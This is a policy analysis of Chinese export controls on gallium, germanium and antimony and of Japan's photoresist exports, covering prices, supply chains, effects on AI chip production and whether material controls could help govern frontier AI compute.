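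China extended its export licences to antimony, a metal used in ammunition and flame retardants, in September 2024. On 2 December the United States tightened its chip controls for the second time since the licences began. The next day China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) banned sales of all three metals to the United States "in principle". It also banned selling the US military any dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, and threatened legal action against anyone, in any country, who passed Chinese supplies on to Americans.

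Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The White House said China would issue general licences, amounting to the "de facto removal" of the controls it had imposed since 2023. But on 9 November China only suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, until 27 November 2026. It kept the licence requirement and the ban on military users, according to Reuters' *China halts ban on gallium, germanium, antimony exports to US* (2025). On 24 November 2026 the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported. The military ban stayed in place, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

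China approved its first gallium shipment to the United States since 2023 around the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026). The shipment was less than one tonne, or under three weeks of US consumption.

### Less metal, higher prices

Wachtmeister compared average monthly exports before the controls with those afterwards, up to October 2025, leaving out the first few disrupted months. The price column gives peak European spot prices relative to their level before the controls.

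| Metal | Change in Chinese exports | Peak rise in European price |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, raw | −66% | +365% |
| Gallium, worked | −4% | n.a. |
| Germanium | −60% | +400% |
| Antimony, raw | −94% | +437% |

Raw gallium became even scarcer in 2025, when Chinese exports fell 94 percent from the year before, according to Hart and Funaiole's CSIS analysis, *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*. AsiaOne reports that China exported more than 15 tonnes of gallium in October 2025 alone. That figure probably includes worked gallium, since it and the 94 percent drop can't both describe raw metal. By the same count, China exported three kilograms in April 2026.

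That month gallium reached a record $1,850 a kilogram outside China, more than three times its price at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady. Licensing keeps the gap open because traders can't freely buy in China and sell in Europe. The average European price of germanium also rose, from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025. According to *Germanium*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary (Tolcin, 2026), China's exports of germanium metal fell from 36,656 kilograms in the first nine months of 2023 to 18,787 in the same months of 2024 and 7,520 in 2025.

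Hart and Funaiole suggest that cheap gallium at home could give Chinese manufacturers an advantage in gallium nitride chips. Wachtmeister notes that China restricts raw gallium much more tightly than worked gallium, which is consistent with wanting to keep more of the processing in China.

### Recycled and rerouted metal

US factories kept running despite the restrictions. They used about 19,700 kilograms of gallium in 2022, 17,800 in 2023, 18,700 in 2024 and an estimated 19,000 in 2025, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), another USGS summary. *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026), an Indian policy paper, concludes from these figures that China raised costs but failed to gain lasting leverage.

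American buyers replaced Chinese gallium mostly with metal from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia. US imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11,000 to 25,000 kilograms, though suppliers that move metal between their own plants in Canada and the United States inflate such figures. Apart from about 3,000 kilograms a year in Japan, the five countries produce no new gallium. They recover gallium from semiconductor factory waste, and most of it originally came from China.

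Recycling can therefore extend the supply of new gallium but not replace it. If, hypothetically, half the gallium factories used became recoverable scrap, each new kilogram would support two kilograms of use over time. Without new metal, the scrap would soon run out too. Neo Performance Materials, the main North American supplier, said in its results for late 2025 that a shortage of scrap was limiting its growth.

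Some Chinese metal also reached the United States indirectly. US customs recorded imports of Chinese gallium until March 2025, long after Chinese customs had stopped recording sales to the United States, which suggests that some of it came through other countries. In July 2025 an American company reported that Chinese suppliers were labelling gallium as other materials and sending it through third countries. Such shipments are hard for inspectors to find because the quantities are small. The 19 tonnes of gallium that the United States uses in a year would fit on one lorry.

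Kumar and Kotasthane's conclusion may be premature. Their price data end in January 2026, three months before the record price, and steady gallium consumption partly reflects recycling, which was running short of scrap. Their case on germanium is weaker because the USGS publishes no recent consumption figures for it. Combined US imports of germanium metal and dioxide fell from about 32,000 kilograms in 2024 to 24,000 in 2025. Kumar and Kotasthane think buyers made up the difference from stocks and recycling, which is plausible but unproven.

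Imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell much further, from 424,000 kilograms in 2022 to 110,000 in 2025. China supplied less than 5 percent of these wafers before the controls, so most of the drop must have other causes. American factories also made more wafers themselves.

### The $3.4 billion estimate

USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) estimates that the US economy would lose $3.4 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion, if China stopped all its net exports of both metals to every country for a year. Gallium alone accounts for $3.1 billion of that loss, or about 0.013 percent of US output.

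The model starts from the 159 tonnes of gallium that China exported, net of imports, in 2022. When that supply disappears, the price rises until other producers make more and buyers use less. For buyers, the relationship is:

Q′ / Q = (P′ / P)^ε

USGS economists estimated the elasticity of demand for gallium at −0.53. Their model has the price rising to about 2.6 times its old level after the cut-off, so buyers outside China use roughly 40 percent less (2.6^−0.53 ≈ 0.6). For germanium, they expected the price to rise only 26 percent and use to fall 5.5 percent, because other countries had more stocks and spare capacity.

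Prices rose much more than this, even though China never stopped all its exports. Germanium's European price increased fivefold, partly because germanium had also become more expensive inside China. Gallium use did not fall as predicted, at least in the United States, partly because few buyers pay the spot price. Imported gallium cost an average of $580 a kilogram in 2025, a third more than in 2022. By the formula, that increase would reduce use by about 14 percent, but use fell by 4 percent.

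Most of the $3.1 billion loss therefore probably never occurred. In the model, only 6 percent of it comes from higher prices, and the rest comes from products that factories can't make without gallium. Even if American factories had bought a year's supply of gallium at the record price, they would have paid about $35 million.

### Where the metals enter an AI data centre

The processor itself contains negligible gallium. Advanced chips use thin layers of silicon-germanium, which fabs deposit using germane gas, but each wafer needs very little germanium.

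Gallium matters more in the power supply. Electricity reaches a data centre at high voltage, and a series of converters reduces it to the roughly one volt a processor needs, losing some energy as heat at each step. Switches made of gallium nitride turn on and off faster than silicon ones and withstand higher voltages, so the converters can be smaller and more efficient. Hart and Funaiole report that data centres use these switches widely. Silicon switches can do the same job less well, so data centres would still run during a gallium shortage, but with bigger converters and more waste heat.

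Optical links connect the servers. Many of the short links use gallium arsenide lasers, and many of the longer ones use indium phosphide lasers. Indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in some lasers, but China has also required export licences for indium since February 2025.

Makers add germanium to the fibre's glass core to raise its refractive index, which keeps the light from escaping. Fibre optics is the largest use of germanium in the United States, and Tolcin lists no substitute for germanium in this use. China has less control over this use than its output suggests, because American fibre makers use germanium dioxide and tetrachloride, and Belgium and Canada supplied 94 percent of US dioxide imports from 2021 to 2024. Belgium's supply may not be secure, because it bought more Chinese germanium after the controls began, and those shipments stopped in May 2025.

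The controls are most likely to affect AI compute through chipmaking equipment. In December 2026 ETNews reported that a shortage of germanium parts was disrupting production at companies that make laser equipment for fabs. If the shortage lasts, it will delay new production lines more than it harms existing ones. Tom's Hardware's *China strategically slows exports of critical materials used in semiconductor fabrication* also reports slower shipments of germanium and quartz to Taiwan. But nobody seems to have documented any loss of AI processors because of gallium or germanium shortages.

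Defence companies have fewer alternatives. Radar and electronic-warfare systems use gallium chips, and Schnebele lists no effective substitute for them. One THAAD missile-defence battery needs about 77 kilograms of gallium. Hart and Funaiole cite public reports that American forces lost several such systems to Iranian strikes in early 2026. China has never suspended its ban on military users, so its controls look better suited to slowing American rearmament than American AI.

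### Why new gallium plants are slow to open

Gallium is not scarce. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 grams per tonne, so 18 million tonnes of bauxite hold as much gallium as the world produced in 2025. The aluminium industry processes many times that much bauxite every year. Refineries dissolve bauxite in caustic soda to extract alumina, and the gallium dissolves with it. A refinery can recover the gallium from this solution by adding ion-exchange equipment.

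Few refineries produce gallium because the market is small. USGS's *Gallium* (2025) puts the average US import price of low-purity gallium at $163 a kilogram in 2020 and $220 in 2024. At the 2024 price, the world's output of about 850 tonnes was worth less than $190 million. Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016.

| Producer of new gallium | Output in 2025 (tonnes) | Capacity (tonnes) |
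|---|---|---|
| China | 900 | 1,600 |
| Russia | 6 | 10 |
| Japan | 3 | 10 |
| Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Ukraine | 0 | About 100 |

Idle plants outside China have a nominal capacity of 111 tonnes a year, equal to 70 percent of China's net exports in 2022. But some of them have not run for a decade, and the USGS economists doubted that they could restart quickly.

Investors also have to consider that China could flood the market whenever it chose, because it has 700 tonnes of spare capacity, more than four times its 2022 net exports. A new plant that broke even at $500 a kilogram, for example, would do very well at $1,850 but go out of business at $220. Kumar and Kotasthane therefore want governments to guarantee a minimum price, take stakes in new producers or require manufacturers to buy from them. The Payne Institute's *Strategic Intervention to Rebuild Semiconductor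 Minerals Capacity in the West* also concludes that the G7 countries could recover a lot of gallium and germanium relative to demand, but only with public support.

Companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, but none of these countries produced new gallium in 2025. The United States last produced any in 1987. In September 2025 its Department of Energy offered up to $6 million for research on recovering gallium from alumina and zinc refining. That November the Department of War awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that will extract gallium and scandium from industrial waste, after initial work in Texas. Hart and Funaiole expect the projects that the US government funds at home and abroad to reach full capacity in mid-2027 at the earliest, four years after China announced its controls.

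Washington has also set up Project Vault, a $12 billion stockpile of strategic minerals. Buying gallium for it now would push prices up further, so the stockpile offers more protection against a future shortage than against the current one.

Germanium comes from zinc ores and coal ash, and the United States already mines some. A mine in Tennessee has been shut since November 2023, and one in Alaska sends part of its concentrate to Canada for refining. Reopening the Tennessee mine would probably be quicker than building a gallium industry. Japan, which makes a little new gallium and recycles much more, is trying to build a wider mineral supply chain with the United States, but political disputes have slowed the work, according to *US, Japan race to secure chip-grade minerals as China curbs exports* (Pao, 2026).

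### China's 2026 controls on Japan

Japan had reason to hurry. In November 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, angered Beijing with remarks about Taiwan, and China began slowing mineral shipments soon afterwards. On 6 January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military, for military purposes, or for any other use that would strengthen Japan's military capabilities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *China Imposes Escalated Export Controls on Dual-Use Items to Japan* that the last category lets officials block sales to civilian companies. Firms in other countries that pass Chinese goods on to Japan in breach of the rules also face penalties.

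Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026) reported that on 29 June China barred 20 Japanese organisations from receiving any dual-use goods and put 20 more on a watch list. Exporters can't use general licences for companies on the watch list and must apply for individual ones, with a risk assessment and a written promise that the goods won't be used for military purposes (Global Times, *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list*, 2026). Japan had imposed similar restrictions on South Korea in 2019.

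China sent Japan no gallium for four months, then shipped 6,000 kilograms in May 2026, when Japan was the only foreign buyer (Nurmamat, 2026, *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*). Germanium shipments were still on hold in June. Japan's imports of dysprosium, a rare earth used in magnets, fell 82 percent in the first half of 2026, and its yttrium imports fell 74 percent, according to Japanese government statistics reported in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026). By July, company filings showed that the shortages were reaching the broader economy (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026, *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*).

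For AI chips, tungsten is a bigger concern than gallium. Japanese companies supply some of the tungsten hexafluoride that fabs use. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) included tungsten among the minerals China was holding back, and Ma (2026), in *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?*, described growing vulnerabilities among chipmakers. A long enough cut in China's tungsten exports could affect South Korean and Taiwanese fabs through their Japanese suppliers, though rerouting might soften the effect.

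Japan did not change course in the first half of the year, and China's commerce ministry complained about this when it announced the June listings. China has also put duties on Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used in chipmaking, as part of the wider dispute.

### Did the metals win concessions on chips?

Wachtmeister thinks, based on their timing, that China probably meant its gallium and germanium licences to deter further US chip controls. If so, they failed. The United States tightened the controls in October 2023, less than three months after the licences took effect, and again in December 2024. China imposed its ban the next day, and Wachtmeister's timeline records no American retreat after that. The United States might have gone further without China's measures, but there is no way to check.

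The United States responded faster to China's restrictions on rare earths than to those on gallium and germanium. On 4 April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, and its magnet exports fell 73 percent in May. At the end of that month the United States banned sales of chip-design software to China. The two governments agreed on 27 June to speed up rare-earth licences, and on 3 July Washington lifted the software ban, which only reversed a step it had taken five weeks earlier. Later in July, however, the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 AI processor to China, which it had stopped in April. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked that decision to the talks over magnets.

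The difference probably comes from how much damage losing each metal would do. Carmakers and many other manufacturers need rare-earth magnets and had little time to find others. The USGS estimated that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium for a year would cost $3.4 billion, and a government that regards AI chips as a matter of national security would be unlikely to trade them to avoid that loss. Gallium and germanium may still have contributed to the Busan deal, since Wachtmeister argues that China's mineral controls as a whole played a significant part in the trade war, but nobody can separate their contribution from that of the rare earths.

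Hart and Funaiole give four possible reasons why so little gallium has reached the United States since Busan: China may have a backlog of licence applications, be concerned about military use, want to help its own manufacturers, or want to keep leverage over Washington. The backlog becomes a less convincing explanation with every month, and the other three reasons could all be true at once.

Keeping the controls costs China very little. The 159 tonnes of gallium it exported in 2022 would have been worth about $70 million at that year's average US import price. The latest suspension lasts two months instead of a year, so Beijing can offer to renew it again in January 2027. The only gallium China is known to have released to the United States so far is one shipment of less than a tonne.

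## Could Japan's chemicals limit China's AI chip production?

Chinese fabs buy almost all of their most advanced photoresist from Japan. A cut-off could hold back Chinese AI chip production for more than a year, but only if almost no photoresist got through, and Japan's export law leaves large gaps. The Japanese government has never ordered such a cut-off, and there is very little evidence for reports in late 2025 that it had quietly begun one.

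### Why DUV resist matters more than EUV resist

Chinese fabs have no EUV machines in production, so they print fine patterns with several DUV exposures. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes how SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes 7-nanometre chips this way. The best DUV machines can print lines about 43 nanometres apart in one exposure. Printing a layer's lines in two sets, with the second in the gaps of the first, can reduce the spacing to about 22 nanometres. Three sets can reduce it to about 14.

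Each extra exposure takes another coat of resist and gives the fab another chance to ruin the chip. If one exposure leaves a chip undamaged with probability y, the share that survives n exposures is:

Y = yⁿ

Suppose a chip has ten fine layers and 99 percent of chips survive each exposure. A fab with EUV machines exposes each layer once and keeps 90 percent of its chips. A fab that needs three DUV exposures per layer keeps 74 percent, and it uses about 3.7 times as many coats of resist on those layers per working chip. Using repeated DUV exposures in place of EUV therefore makes China more dependent on DUV resist.

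A resist works only with the wavelength of light it is designed for. The finest DUV layers need immersion argon fluoride (ArF) resist, which is made for 193-nanometre light and for machines that put water between the lens and the wafer to resolve more detail. Coarser layers use dry ArF resist, krypton fluoride (KrF) resist for 248-nanometre light, or older types. An AI processor has layers of every kind, so making one takes nearly all of these resists.

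Japanese firms dominate EUV resist most completely, but Chinese fabs have no use for it for now, as Roger Sheng of the research firm Gartner points out in China Daily's *China unfazed by Japan’s possible bans*. They would need it if China built EUV machines that could run in production. Beijing seems to be preparing for that, since it introduced its first testing standard for EUV resist in October 2025.

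### How much resist does China make?

*포토레지스트 '동정신소재' 없으면 'CXMT'도 없다* (Bae, 2026), a Korean report on China's photoresist makers, gives the size of the Chinese market for each type of photoresist. The undated figures for the share made in China come from the Commercial Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, as cited in TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports* (2025).

| Resist for chipmaking | Light | Chinese market, 2024 (yuan) | Made in China |
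|---|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line | 436 and 365 nm | 578 million | n.a. |
| KrF | 248 nm | 2,484 million | About 5% |
| ArF, dry | 193 nm | 443 million | Almost none |
| ArF, immersion | 193 nm | 1,012 million | Almost none |
| Photosensitive polyimide (mostly packaging) | n.a. | 837 million | n.a. |

TrendForce also gives an overall figure of about 10 percent for 2024. This is consistent with the other figures if Chinese firms supplied a little under a third of the g-line, i-line and polyimide markets, which is plausible because these products are easier to make.

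The widely quoted target of 40 percent for 2026 is harder to believe. TrendForce took it from Asia Times, which took it from a columnist writing under the pen name Kong Yiji, so it may not be an official target. Even if Chinese firms had supplied all the g-line, i-line and polyimide in the 2024 market, reaching 40 percent overall would also have required about 29 percent of the KrF market, nearly six times their reported share of it.

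Few Chinese makers of advanced resist have published sales figures. Jiangsu Nata Opto-electronic Material told China Daily that sales of its ArF resist exceeded 10 million yuan ($1.43 million) in 2024 and that supply was stable in 2025. Ten million yuan is about 0.7 percent of what Chinese fabs spent on both kinds of ArF resist. Beijing Kehua, a subsidiary of Red Avenue New Materials, has KrF resists for use in 45-nanometre chips, according to Kong, who gives no volumes. A Peking University team has made resists more stable, but only in the laboratory.

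Chen (2026) reports in *China's chip material makers riding the AI boom close in on Japan* that Chinese material makers were investing faster in advanced products by July 2026. But in late August, Bae still found that China is much less self-sufficient in KrF and ArF resists than in older ones. Nobody appears to have published a 2026 figure to check against the 40 percent target.

A firm that succeeds would have a large market. CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, the type of memory used to build HBM, spent 1.4 billion yuan on resist in 2025. That was about a fifth of what analysts expected all Chinese chipmakers to spend that year. A supplier that won a tenth of CXMT's orders would sell more than ten times as much resist as Nata's ArF line did in 2024. CXMT doesn't disclose how much it buys from each supplier, so it's unclear from its accounts whether any Chinese firm is close to that share.

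### Did Japan stop shipping resist in 2025?

Around 18 and 19 November 2025, less than two weeks after Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan, rumours spread across Chinese social media that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had suspended resist shipments to China. Asia Times found obvious faults in the claims. Canon and Nikon make lithography machines, not resist, and Mitsubishi Chemical makes a raw material for it. Even the posts described slow approvals and late deliveries rather than a ban.

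Asia Times suspected that Chinese stock speculators had spread the story. Shares in Anhui Guofeng New Materials, which investors hoped would fill a gap in supply, rose 46.5 percent in the four trading days from 19 to 24 November.

Later coverage stated the claims more firmly. On 1 December, Asia Business Daily's *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments* reported that Japan had "effectively halted" shipments and that insiders in both countries considered the matter settled. It cited Asia Times as a source for the claim that shipments had stopped completely, although Asia Times had called the claims unverified, and it treated the mention of Canon and Nikon as a sign that the measure was real.

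Two days later TrendForce relayed a more plausible version of the rumour from the Commercial Times. Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, which do make ArF resist, had supposedly paused shipments to certain Chinese fabs. The newspaper's industry sources also suggested that the rumour grew out of Shin-Etsu limiting sales to smaller Chinese customers because it was short of KrF capacity.

In January 2026, after China had banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan and speculation about Japanese retaliation had revived, sources at the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong told China Daily that there was no Japanese ban. Both companies had reason to sound calm, and China Daily is state-owned. Yi Rongkun, general manager of Xiamen Hengkun New Material Technology, is a more credible source because his company works in the photoresist business and would gain from a scare. He had not heard of any customer whose production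 had suffered.

The trade figures published since then are too broad to settle the matter. Japan's exports to China rose 15 percent in the first ten months of 2026, to 17.7 trillion yen, according to Xinhua's *Japan's imports from China set to hit record high in 2026* (2026). But Chinese chipmakers spend only about 150 billion yen a year on resist, less than 1 percent of those exports, so resist shipments could have stopped altogether without noticeably changing the total. Japan's chip exports to China also grew by nearly 48 percent in 2025, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s chip exports to China rise in 2025 despite geopolitics* (2026), but chips are a different product and most of that year came before the rumours.

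Resist's short shelf life is better evidence against a complete halt in Japanese shipments. The Commercial Times says high-end resist lasts three to six months. If Japan had stopped all shipments in mid-November 2025, Chinese fabs would have run out of usable resist by about May 2026. In late August, Bae was still describing CXMT as expanding its capacity. Another columnist quoted by Asia Times puts the shelf life at six to 12 months, which would weaken the argument. A complete halt almost certainly never happened, but a single supplier may have held back some deliveries to some fabs, and outsiders would have trouble telling that apart from an ordinary shortage.

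The rumour has persisted despite the evidence against it. In July 2026 the Taiwanese edition of the *Epoch Times*, a newspaper hostile to Beijing, again reported market talk of a full cut-off.

### The 20 percent claim

Much of the coverage cited as a precedent the claim that Shin-Etsu halted resist deliveries to China in 2021 and SMIC's efficiency fell by 20 percent. TrendForce repeated the claim with the word "reportedly". Asia Times quotes it from Kong Yiji, the pseudonymous columnist who also supplied the 40 percent target. Kong cites no document, and "efficiency" could mean the share of capacity in use, the share of chips that work or something else.

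SMIC's own accounts don't fit the claim. Its factories ran at 98 to 101 percent of capacity throughout 2021, according to its quarterly reports, and its revenue rose 39 percent. Those figures are consistent with a brief problem on one production line, but not with a fall of a fifth across the company.

Even by Kong's account, Shin-Etsu stopped deliveries in 2021 because of production constraints, and the Japanese government played no part. The innocent explanation for the 2025 rumour is very similar, with Shin-Etsu again running short and small customers losing out. A supplier with limited capacity can hurt Chinese fabs without any export control.

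### What Japan's law covers

Japan's controls on chip exports to China apply mainly to machines. They rest on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, whose Article 48 lets the government require a licence for goods whose export "is deemed to obstruct the maintenance of international peace and security", even when no international agreement lists them. METI used this power in 2023 to add 23 types of chipmaking equipment. It issued the rules on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

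The rules do not explicitly target any country. Exporters can use a general bulk licence for 42 preferred destinations, including the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, but need an individual licence or a more restrictive bulk licence for about 160 others, including China. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025), Japan, unlike the United States, does not start from a presumption that it will refuse a licence.

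METI has since lengthened the list. In September 2024 it added certain electron microscopes and the technology for the newest type of transistor. A January 2025 proposal, translated by CSIS in *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025), covered test equipment, design software and materials, and took effect on 28 May 2025. The materials include fluorides of silicon and germanium, according to TIMEWELL, a company that sells export-control software. In November 2025 METI announced a few more additions, including a type of programmable chip, in *Update on Japan’s Export Controls* (2025), a set of slides for exporters. In October 2026 it opened another revision for public comment, TIMEWELL reports.

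China depends on DUV resist, but the additions these sources describe don't include it, and neither did the 2019 order against South Korea. The resist on Japan's list is a kind that China can't yet use.

METI could close that gap by listing ArF and KrF resist under Article 48. The 2023 and 2025 changes each took about four months from announcement to enforcement. Chinese firms used the 2023 delay to stock up on chipmaking equipment. China imported $5 billion of it that June and July, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. A similar warning would help Chinese fabs much less with resist, which can't be stored for years as machines can.

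METI also has catch-all powers to control unlisted goods when it has concerns about their use in weapons. It widened the rules for conventional weapons in 2025 after finding Japanese parts in Russian arms. The goods highlighted in its slides include machine tools and integrated circuits, but not resist. To use these powers against resist exports, METI would have to argue that a particular Chinese fab served the military. CSIS found in March 2025 that no American ally had publicly placed a Chinese AI or chip firm under controls of this kind.

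### Resist that never passes through Japan

Japan has little legal control over goods once they have left the country. It has no equivalent to the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over some foreign-made products that rely on American technology. According to *Who controls compute supply chains* (2026), a forum post by a self-described non-expert, METI relies on exporters to report re-exports voluntarily and can't punish those who don't.

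According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese firms responded to Japan's 2019 restrictions on chemical exports to South Korea by moving production of the restricted chemicals to subsidiaries there. The evidence for that shift is thinner than CSIS implies, but firms can avoid Japanese controls by producing abroad, and this loophole is wider for resist now than it was in 2019. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo already makes resist in South Korea and JSR's joint venture makes it in Belgium, and neither needs a METI licence to ship from there to China. The Japanese government would need Seoul and Brussels to act too, and probably Washington, since the American company Qnity, DuPont's electronics business until November 2025, also sells advanced resist.

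The United States would be the most willing to see Japan's chemicals restricted. In October 2024, as American lawmakers pressed Japan for tighter controls, the Taiwan-based magazine Domino Theory suggested that the United States might also want Japan to restrict photoresist. A bill before Congress would extend American equipment controls to older chipmaking machines and ask allies to match them. A House committee approved it 36 to 8 in April 2026, but neither chamber had passed it by July, according to TIMEWELL.

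### Why China taxed a chemical it needs

On 8 September 2026 China began demanding cash deposits of up to 99.2 percent on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to deposit thin films of silicon and its compounds. Fortune's *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical* (2026) names Shin-Etsu and Denal Silane among the exporters affected. China's commerce ministry says Japanese firms harmed Chinese producers by dumping the gas, or selling it at unfairly low prices. The measure is provisional until the ministry finishes its investigation. Minoru Kihara, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, protested and promised to "respond appropriately".

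Japan leads the world in the ultrapure grade that chipmakers need, so China has made its own fabs pay up to twice as much for an input they can't easily do without. The fabs can afford this because any one material is a small part of a wafer's cost.

For Chinese producers of the gas, the change is much larger. If the Japanese price before the duty is P and the duty is t, a Chinese firm can win an order at any price up to:

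P × (1 + t)

With a 99.2 percent duty on the Japanese gas, a Chinese firm whose costs are 80 percent above the pre-duty Japanese price can still undercut the price fabs pay for the import. Fabs therefore have a reason to test the local gas, which they lacked when the Japanese gas was both better and cheaper. South Korea subsidized such tests after 2019. China is making fabs pay for them through higher gas prices, but they can still buy the Japanese gas if the local product fails.

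Politics must explain part of the timing, because the duty is one of several measures China has taken against Japan since Takaichi's remarks. But choosing dichlorosilane also makes commercial sense. An AP story carried by Fortune describes the world market for it as highly competitive, so Chinese fabs can buy it elsewhere. The same duty on ArF resist would have raised costs for SMIC and CXMT, which have no alternative they could buy in quantity.

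### What a cut would do to Chinese AI chips

The case for a Japanese cut rests on time. In the hypothetical fab, a large enough stock could cover any delay. A stock of resist can't last longer than the resist stays usable, which puts a floor under the loss:

weeks lost ≥ (T − L) × (u − a) / u

L is the shelf life in weeks, T is the time to a full replacement, a is the share other suppliers cover, and u is use per chip. If T is two years, the time Tokyo Ohka Kogyo gave for a new resist, and L is 26 weeks, a fab with no other supplier would lose at least 78 weeks of production. If South Korean, Belgian and American plants covered half its needs, it would lose at least 39 weeks.

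These losses would probably reach AI chips last, because AI chips take few wafers. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a note from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that China can make the equivalent of 227,400 to 606,400 of Nvidia's Hopper processors a year. (Hopper is the generation before Blackwell.) If each processor takes two large chips, 60 such chips fit on a wafer and only 30 percent of them work, even the higher estimate would require only about 67,000 wafers a year, while SMIC processes millions.

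If each of those wafers took 60 coats of resist at 2 millilitres a coat, China's AI processor industry would use about 8,000 litres a year. These inputs are all guesses, but even if the total were several times higher, the resist would fit in one shipping container. Beijing could reserve whatever resist it had for AI chips and let makers of phone and car chips go short. Smugglers would also need to bring in only a little. An export cut that let small amounts through could therefore badly damage China's chip industry while barely affecting its AI processor production.

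China can also buy computing power directly. IAPS estimated that American rules in force when it wrote would let Nvidia and AMD sell China about 900,000 processors equivalent to the H200, a late Hopper model, and that this was about two years of Chinese production. If Japan stopped Chinese AI chip production for a year and a half, the 78 weeks in the example above, China would lose less computing power than those rules allowed it to buy, although Beijing might not let its companies buy that many chips.

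### Would a cut speed up China's own resist?

Chinese commentary mostly predicts that a ban would backfire. He Hui of the research firm Omdia told China Daily that it would "only accelerate" China's move to local suppliers, and cited South Korea's experience after 2019. South Korea is a weak example, because it replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride far more quickly than Japanese resist. China has more money than South Korea, but its suppliers have fewer test results from advanced chipmakers to learn from.

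An unnamed executive at a Chinese equipment company said that China could withstand a ban better than South Korea had. That may be right for Chinese industry as a whole, since most of its chips use older processes, but it is less likely to be right for a 7-nanometre line.

Chipmaking equipment is a second comparison, because Japan has restricted its export since 2023. Japan's five largest equipment makers sold 1.47 trillion yen ($9.2 billion) of goods in China in the year to March 2026, which Nikkei Asia called their first ever decline there. Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’* (2026) blames the restrictions. Nikkei attributed the fall to Beijing's support for domestic firms, and that support began before the restrictions. Chinese buyers had also stocked up earlier. Around half of Japan's equipment exports went to China in the first three quarters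 of 2024, so some decline was to be expected even without the restrictions. The figures show that Chinese firms can take business from Japanese ones, but not that the restrictions caused it.

A ban would force China's fabs to use Chinese resist, run it on real wafers and send the results back to its makers, which no subsidy has achieved so far. Japanese firms' lead consists largely of such data. Nata, which has 10 million yuan of ArF sales, would gain more from a year of forced testing at SMIC than from many years of competing for occasional orders.

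Japanese resist makers would lose a market worth at most about 150 billion yen a year, but Chinese retaliation could cost Japan far more. The five equipment makers alone sell nearly ten times as much in China as the resist market is worth. China's exports of unwrought tungsten to Japan were already 94.7 percent lower in August 2026 than a year earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). Tokyo was also divided over the much milder equipment controls because some officials and business leaders feared provoking Beijing and hurting firms that rely on Chinese customers, according to a commentary on allied export controls from MIT Center for International Studies.

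## Could material controls serve to govern frontier AI?

Governments have restricted chip materials during diplomatic disputes, to slow a rival's armed forces and to protect their own factories. Governing frontier AI is harder, because a government would have to reduce the computing power available to the most advanced AI projects soon enough to matter, and be able to check that it had done so. Finished chips and chipmaking machines suit that purpose better than materials. Materials may be most useful as a source of information about who is making chips, but a supplier gets that information only while it keeps selling.

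### Chips, machines and materials compared

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI: outsiders can detect it, its owners can withhold it, anyone can measure it, and very few firms make it. They rate compute high on all four, and none of the other inputs they rate (data, algorithms and talent) high on any. For instance, nobody can take back an algorithm once it is published, whereas two companies can't use the same chip at once.

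Sastry and colleagues rated compute as a whole. The table extends their scale to machines and materials, based on what happened to each in shortages and under export controls.

| Property | Finished AI chips | Chipmaking machines | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | High | Low |
| Excludable | High | High before delivery, medium after | High before delivery, low after |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Low |
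| Concentrated supply | High | High | High for EUV resist, mask blanks and build-up film; medium for most gases |

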